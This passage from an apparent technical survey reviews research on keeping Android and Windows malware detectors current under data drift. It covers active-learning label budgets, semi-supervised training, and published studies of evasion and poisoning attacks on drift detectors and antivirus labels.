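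### Why detectors need new labels every month

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of Android apps and tested it on later ones. Its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed malware, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. Over seven years, a detector without updates missed 38% of malicious apps on average. Malware authors add functions, rewrite their programs to avoid detection and create new families of related programs, while the makers of ordinary apps release updates.

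Analysts cannot label every new app. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of more than 300,000 new malicious Android programs a month and about 80 reviews per analyst per day. At that rate, one analyst would need 3,750 working days to review one month's malware. Teams therefore use a query strategy to pick a few of the new apps each month, have analysts label those, retrain the detector and use it on the next month's apps. The Android experiments below mostly allow 50 to 400 labels a month, and 400 is about a week's work for one analyst.

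### Apps whose neighbours disagree

Chen and colleagues wanted a detector that would classify a new malware family as malware, or at least flag it as unfamiliar. Their network has an encoder, which turns each app into a list of numbers, and a classifier that uses this list. Training pushes benign and malicious apps at least $2m$ apart, where $m$ is a fixed distance. It keeps benign apps within $m$ of each other, does the same for malicious apps, and pulls apps of the same malware family as close together as possible. An ordinary version of this training, which treated each family as unrelated to the others, placed about half of a new family in or near the benign region.

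The query strategy compares each new app $x$ with the labelled apps nearest to it. It assumes that the predicted label $\hat y$ is true and computes how badly $x$ would then fit among its neighbours:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\max(0,\,d_j-m)+\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}\max(0,\,2m-d_j)-\lambda\log P(\hat y|x).$$

Here $S$ is the set of neighbours whose label matches the prediction, $D$ is the set of the other neighbours, $d_j$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the classifier's own uncertainty. Analysts label the apps with the highest scores.

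Suppose $m=1$ and the model predicts that an app is benign. If all its neighbours are benign and at a distance of 0.5, the first two terms are zero. If some neighbours are benign at a distance of 1.2 and others are malicious at a distance of 0.8, the two terms add up to $0.2+1.2=1.4$, even if the classifier is confident.

The table gives average F1 scores on apps from July 2013 to December 2018. CADE is an earlier method for finding apps far from every known group, and its column shows the better of two versions that Chen and colleagues improved.

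| Labels per month | Best published method | Improved CADE | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| 100 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| 200 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| 400 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 93.5 |

With 50 labels a month, the new method did about as well as the best published one did with 400. This eightfold reduction in labels reflects an accuracy lead of only 1.5 points at 50 labels, because the published methods gained so little from extra labels that they needed 350 more a month to close the gap. Compared with the improved CADE, the reduction was between twofold and fourfold.

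The query strategy also contributed less than the encoder. With 200 labels a month, the best published method scored 88.5. Replacing its classifier with the new network while keeping uncertainty sampling raised this to 91.5, and then switching to the new query strategy raised it to 92.7.

The query strategy seems to help most when a new family appears suddenly. In June 2014, both the new detector and a support vector machine missed every app from the Mecor ransomware family, which made up 47% of their false negatives. The new strategy picked some Mecor apps for labelling that month, and the detector's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling with the support vector machine picked none for the rest of the year. Attenberg and Provost had seen a similar failure with newsgroup posts.

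### Twelve years of data

Haque and colleagues tested the method on LAMDA, a collection of about a million Android apps from 2013 to January 2025. They report an F1 score of 43% with 400 labels a month. Their own system, CITADEL, reached 77.7%.

CITADEL also learns from unlabelled apps, using FixMatch, the method for learning from few labels that appeared in the robust training experiments. The model predicts a class for a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled app. If it is at least 95% confident, it trains on a more heavily altered copy with that prediction as the label. FixMatch normally alters images by rotating or recolouring them, but CITADEL represents an app as a list of yes-or-no features, such as "asks for permission to send text messages". It therefore flips each feature at random, with a probability of 1% for the lightly altered copy and 5% for the heavily altered one.

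| System, with 400 labels a month | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.4% | 3.5% | 92.0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.3% | 3.6% | 91.8% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 43.0% | 2.5% | 89.8% |
| MORSE (earlier use of FixMatch) | 64.5% | 33.8% | 11.7% |
| CITADEL's training, random labels | 36.1% | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| CITADEL | 77.7% | 24.0% | 2.3% |

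The 43% reflects an unusual failure in which Chen and colleagues' detector caught nearly all the malware but also flagged nine out of ten benign apps. Without retraining, the same model had flagged only 1.7% of benign apps, so training on the new labels apparently caused the increase. Two much simpler models failed in the same way. The cause may therefore be something in the data or the shared set-up, which makes the result weak evidence against this particular method.

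Results on another dataset, of apps from 2019 to 2021, give more reason for caution. Chen and colleagues had reported an F1 of 85.8% with 400 labels a month. Haque and colleagues got 75.5% when they reran the method and 82.7% with CITADEL, so CITADEL beat the rerun but not the original figure. They say they kept the validation apps out of retraining, which may partly explain why the rerun scored lower than the original.

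For most of its span, LAMDA also does not test rare classes, because malware is too common in it. Until 2022, malware made up between about a fifth and a half of each year's apps, whereas Chen and colleagues put the benign share of AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, at 94%. The last months have too little malware instead. For example, January 2025 has 23 malicious apps and 44,640 benign ones, so a detector that flagged 2.3% of benign apps would raise about 1,000 false alarms to find at most 23 malicious apps. The reported scores are averages over months, so January 2025 counts as much as a month with thousands of malicious apps.

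The choice of which apps to label made the clearest difference in the table. With the same training method and budget, labelling randomly chosen apps gave an F1 of 36.1%, and CITADEL's selection roughly doubled it. Haque and colleagues choose apps by adding three scores: the gap between the two class probabilities, the model's confidence, and the distance to the nearest labelled app. With two classes, the gap is always one less than twice the confidence, so the two scores are identical after rescaling. The rule therefore counts uncertainty twice and adds distance. Uncertainty alone already reached 75.7%, and distance alone 75.3%.

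CITADEL also needs labels for only 40% of its first year of data. On the collection that begins in 2012, this leaves about 18,400 apps unlabelled, which would take a team 46 months to label at 400 a month.

### How much a tenth of the labels buys

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compares eight query strategies and two pseudo-labelling methods on the same detectors. It uses two datasets: ELSA, which contains Android apps, with nine benign apps for each malicious one, and EMBER, which contains 1.5 million Windows files. The table gives average F1 scores for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), with the threshold set so that 1% of benign files trigger an alarm.

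| How new files got their labels | ELSA | EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| 1% chosen at random | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| 1% chosen by entropy | 78.4 | 68.3 |
| 1% chosen by BADGE | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| 10% chosen at random | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| 10% chosen by entropy | 83.6 | 90.4 |
| 10% chosen by BADGE | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| All of them | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| Pseudo-labels only, for 10% | 78.0 | 60.3 |
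| Pseudo-labels only, for 80% | 75.0 | 56.1 |

Labelling a tenth of the files came within two points of labelling all of them, and at that budget entropy sampling was clearly better than random sampling. At a 1% budget on EMBER, entropy sampling was more than eight points worse than random sampling. At 1%, core-set selection did worse than not updating the detector on both collections, and so did margin sampling on ELSA. Minnei and colleagues explain that a very small batch can consist mostly of outliers or of one class. BADGE, which also spreads its queries out, was the safest choice at low budgets.

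Labeling 10% of the files can still be a lot of work. If EMBER's files arrived evenly over two years, 10% would be about 6,250 files a month, which would take one analyst 78 working days. On ELSA, 10% is about 460 apps a month, close to the largest budget in the Android experiments above.

Pseudo-labels on their own made the detectors worse, and adding more usually did more harm. The model labels new files using what it learned from old ones, so it mislabels the drifted files and then trains on its mistakes. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier system, DroidEvolver, that updated itself this way and quickly poisoned itself without any attacker.

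Pseudo-labels did help when they followed a round of real labels. Minnei and colleagues had the learner request labels from analysts, retrain, and only then pseudo-label the files it classified with high confidence. This gave clear gains when analysts labelled less than about 2% of new files, and the best results used pseudo-labels for only 10% or 20% of them. With larger budgets the gains faded, and wrong pseudo-labels sometimes cancelled them.

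To see why some updates worked better, they counted the features whose link to malware or benign files stayed the same between the training data and the next batch, then subtracted the number whose link changed. Detectors tended to score higher when this difference was larger, with correlations of 0.58 on ELSA and 0.72 on EMBER. The measure explains past results, but computing it requires labels for the whole new batch, so it cannot serve as a low-effort alarm.

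### Getting past the classifier and the analyst

None of these experiments included an attacker who knew about the selection. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies such an attacker. The defender has a classifier, which calls each file malicious or benign, and a separate drift detector, which ranks files by how little they resemble the training data. Analysts inspect the $k$ highest-ranked files and block any malware they find. A malicious file therefore succeeds only if the classifier calls it benign and the drift detector leaves it out of the top $k$.

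An analyst examines the files that the learner selects, so an attacker wants malware to avoid selection, unlike the poison in earlier sections, which the attacker adjusts to be selected. The defender retrains on the most drifted files, so an attacker who also wants to poison the next training set must make the poison look unusual enough to be included, while making the malware that later relies on it look ordinary.

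The two collections differ in how skewed they are and in what an attacker can change.

| | Bodmas (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|
| Training files, malicious and benign | 4,741 and 17,565 | 4,542 and 40,947 |
| Files two months later, malicious and benign | 2,494 and 3,718 | 406 and 3,697 |
| Share of later files inspected when $k=500$ | 8% | 12% |
| Features open to change | 17 of 2,381 | All 16,978, at most 500 at once |

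Malware makes up 21% of the Bodmas training files and 40% of the later ones, but stays at about 10% on AndroZoo. The defender duplicates randomly chosen malicious files until both classes are equally common in training. $k$ is 500 in most tests and 200 in one.

The attacker has no access to the defender's models but knows 10% of the malicious and 10% of the benign training files, and trains substitute models on them. The attacker may only add to a file, so that the program still works, and makes the same changes to all malware.

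Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. On Bodmas, the success rate rose from about 78% with the smallest changes to between 96% and 100% with the largest, depending on the substitute model. On AndroZoo, it rose from about 72% to between 95% and 99%. The drift detector changed this pattern in a way that depended on what the detector measured.

CADE, which Yang and colleagues used as one of their two drift detectors, measures the distance to the centre of each class. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the file from them. For a file at distance $d_i$ from the centre of class $i$, the anomaly score is

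$$\frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{b\,\tilde d_i},$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance for training files of that class and $b$ is a constant. CADE takes the lower of the scores for the two classes, so it ranks a file as drifted only if the file fits neither. Very large changes produce feature values that no training file had. The autoencoder then places the file far from the benign centre, and CADE sends it to an analyst. Past a certain size, larger changes therefore lowered the attacker's overall success.

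The other detector, Transcendent, was less likely to flag files that had been changed a lot. In these experiments it measured how far a file lay from the boundary between the classes. It therefore treats a file deep on the benign side as typical of that class, even if the file is unlike any benign file in the training data. An attack that pushes malware far across the boundary can evade both the classifier and Transcendent.

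This seems to favour CADE, but Chen and colleagues found that CADE often missed new malware families when most apps were benign, as they are in practice. A team that picks a drift detector for its resistance to attack may therefore miss more ordinary drift.

### When more poison helps the attacker less

In the poisoning experiments, the attacker planted a clean-label backdoor by adding a trigger to benign files, then later put the same trigger on malware. More poison generally made the classifier easier to fool or made no difference, but against drift detectors built on an autoencoder, more poison could make the attack less successful.

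The table shows one Bodmas case, in which the attacker and the defender each use the smaller of two autoencoders. The last column gives the average distance from malware carrying the trigger to the benign centre in the defender's autoencoder.

| Poisoned files in training | Success against the classifier alone | Distance from the benign centre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.1% | 1.15 |
| 500 | 90.0% | 1.90 |
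| 1,000 | 91.3% | 2.33 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the growing distance to the autoencoder's other task, which is to rebuild every training file. To do this, it must give different poisoned files different positions, but this autoencoder describes each file with only eight numbers, and there is little room near the benign centre. As poisoned files accumulate, the network moves files with the trigger outwards, where they look drifted. The effect was weaker or absent in some other settings. With a larger autoencoder on Bodmas, 1,000 poisoned files ended up slightly closer to the centre than 100 did.

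In these experiments, Yang and colleagues simplify retraining by assuming that every file added to the training set is poison, to isolate its effect. In practice, real drifted files would compete with the poison for selection, and those selected would also change the model. The number of added files reached 1,000 on Bodmas and 4,000 on AndroZoo, although the analysts can closely inspect only 500. Yang and colleagues also assume that the defender gives the added files a rough check that always yields the right label. The experiments therefore show how drift detectors react to poison, but do not estimate how often such an attack would succeed against a working team.

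A fixed inspection budget also has a weakness that does not depend on the detector. If many legitimate programs change in the same month, they fill the top 500, and malware with a moderate drift score is not inspected. A team could reserve some inspections for random files outside the top group. On AndroZoo, 50 random checks, a tenth of the budget, among the other 3,600 files would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one malicious file if 100 were hidden there, but a 1.4% chance if there were only one. Random checks would therefore mainly help against large campaigns. Yang and colleagues did not test them.

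### Hardening a detector that keeps adapting

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026) tests whether adversarial training can protect a detector that adapts to drift. The detector, AdvDA, learns from many old labelled files and a few new ones. A second network learns to classify files as old or new from the detector's internal features, while the detector learns features that make this impossible. What the detector learns about old malware should then carry over to new malware.

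The Windows malware experiments used two attacks. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack from the section on adversarial examples, had full access to the model and fooled the unprotected detector 100% of the time. MalGuise needs only the detector's prediction scores and alters the program itself without changing what it does. It succeeded 13% of the time. The 100% figure probably overstates the practical danger, because gradient descent changes the numbers that describe a file, and a working program with those numbers may not exist.

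The defence was to continue training AdvDA on attacked versions of its labelled files. Which files to attack turned out to matter.

| Attack used in training and testing | No defence | New files altered | Old and new files altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100% | 28.6% | As low as 3.2% |
| MalGuise | 13% | 5.1% | 3.2% |

The detector had to be trained on altered versions of both the old and new files to resist gradient descent. Altering only the new files was enough against MalGuise, and the detector still found about as much unaltered malware as before. Altering the old files as well lowered MalGuise's success by less than two more points, but it made the detector 32% to 44% worse at finding malware and training took 76.8 times as long.

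Defending against either attack gave no protection against the other. A team that trains its detector only against gradient-descent attacks, as earlier defences for this kind of model did, would still be vulnerable to an attacker who alters real programs. As with images, neither defence needs extra labels, but both take extra computing time whenever the team adapts the detector to new data.

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the classifier labels the malware benign. Their evaluation does not include analysts who inspect drifted files, so their success rates are not comparable with those of Yang and colleagues.

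### Labels from antivirus engines

Most of these experiments take their labels from antivirus engines rather than analysts. Researchers commonly use VirusTotal, a service that runs each uploaded file through dozens of engines. For their newer collection, Chen and colleagues counted an app as malicious if more than 15 engines flagged it and as benign if none did. This leaves out apps that 1 to 15 engines flagged, which analysts would probably find hardest to label.

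They also used the labels as they stood years later, assuming that antivirus engines eventually agree on the right answer. A team that retrains every month cannot wait that long. Haque and colleagues note that antivirus companies may take weeks to agree on a new variant, so real monthly labels are likely to be worse than those in the experiments, especially for new families.

An attacker can also corrupt these labels. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) put small malicious-looking patterns into harmless apps, which led antivirus engines to flag them. When such apps made up 1% of the training data, several kinds of detector became unusable. Altering 0.015% of the data was enough to make a detector flag a particular harmless app that the attacker had not touched. In a training set the size of Chen and colleagues' first year, 0.015% is about five apps.

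Clean-label poisoning assumes that whoever labels the data gets it right, and the attack gets around that assumption. A team whose own analysts review the selected apps should be safer, since an analyst can see that the program does nothing harmful. But the engines usually label the large initial training set. A random check of 300 apps from that set would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned app if 1% were poisoned, but only about a 5% chance if five out of 30,000 were.

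### Learning from files that nobody reviewed

Semi-supervised methods such as CITADEL need fewer labels because they also train on apps that no analyst has reviewed. As with pseudo-labelled images, this lets planted files influence the model even if the query strategy never selects them.

Carlini (2021) showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that an attacker could make image classifiers assign a chosen image to any class by planting unlabelled images that made up only 0.1% of the data. The planted images formed a gradual path from a correctly labelled image of the desired class to the chosen image, and the model spread the label along the path through its own predictions. The more accurate semi-supervised methods were also more vulnerable, so better training alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

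LAMDA averaged roughly 7,300 apps a month before 2025, and 0.1% of that is about seven apps. An attack on a malware detector may need more, because a gradual path is harder to build when an app's features are mostly yes-or-no values and each planted app has to be a real file. Carlini's experiments used images, so they do not show how much harder it is.

Malware can also damage the classifier without any such plan. If the model is confident that a malicious app is benign, the app enters training labeled benign and makes similar malware harder to catch. CITADEL missed 24% of the malware on LAMDA. In a month with 2,800 malicious apps, it would miss about 670 at that rate, more than the 400 apps that analysts label. Only missed apps that the model considers benign with over 95% confidence would enter training with the wrong label, but an attacker who can fool the classifier would try to exceed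 that threshold.

Haque and colleagues acknowledge the risk of clean-label poisoning and argue that combining several selection criteria reduces it. However, these criteria determine which apps analysts see and do not affect what the model learns from the rest. Chen and colleagues, whose method does not use unlabelled apps, also describe defending active learning against poisoning as an open problem.

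Whether pseudo-labels are worth the risk depends on how many new files analysts can label. Minnei and colleagues found that pseudo-labels helped mainly when analysts labelled less than about 2% of new files. A team that labels more than that could do without them and lose little accuracy. Other teams could limit pseudo-labels to files from sources they trust, although criminals can contribute to many of the sources that supply the newest malware. Haque and colleagues never tested CITADEL's query strategy with training on labelled apps alone, so their results do not show how much accuracy CITADEL would lose without pseudo-labels.
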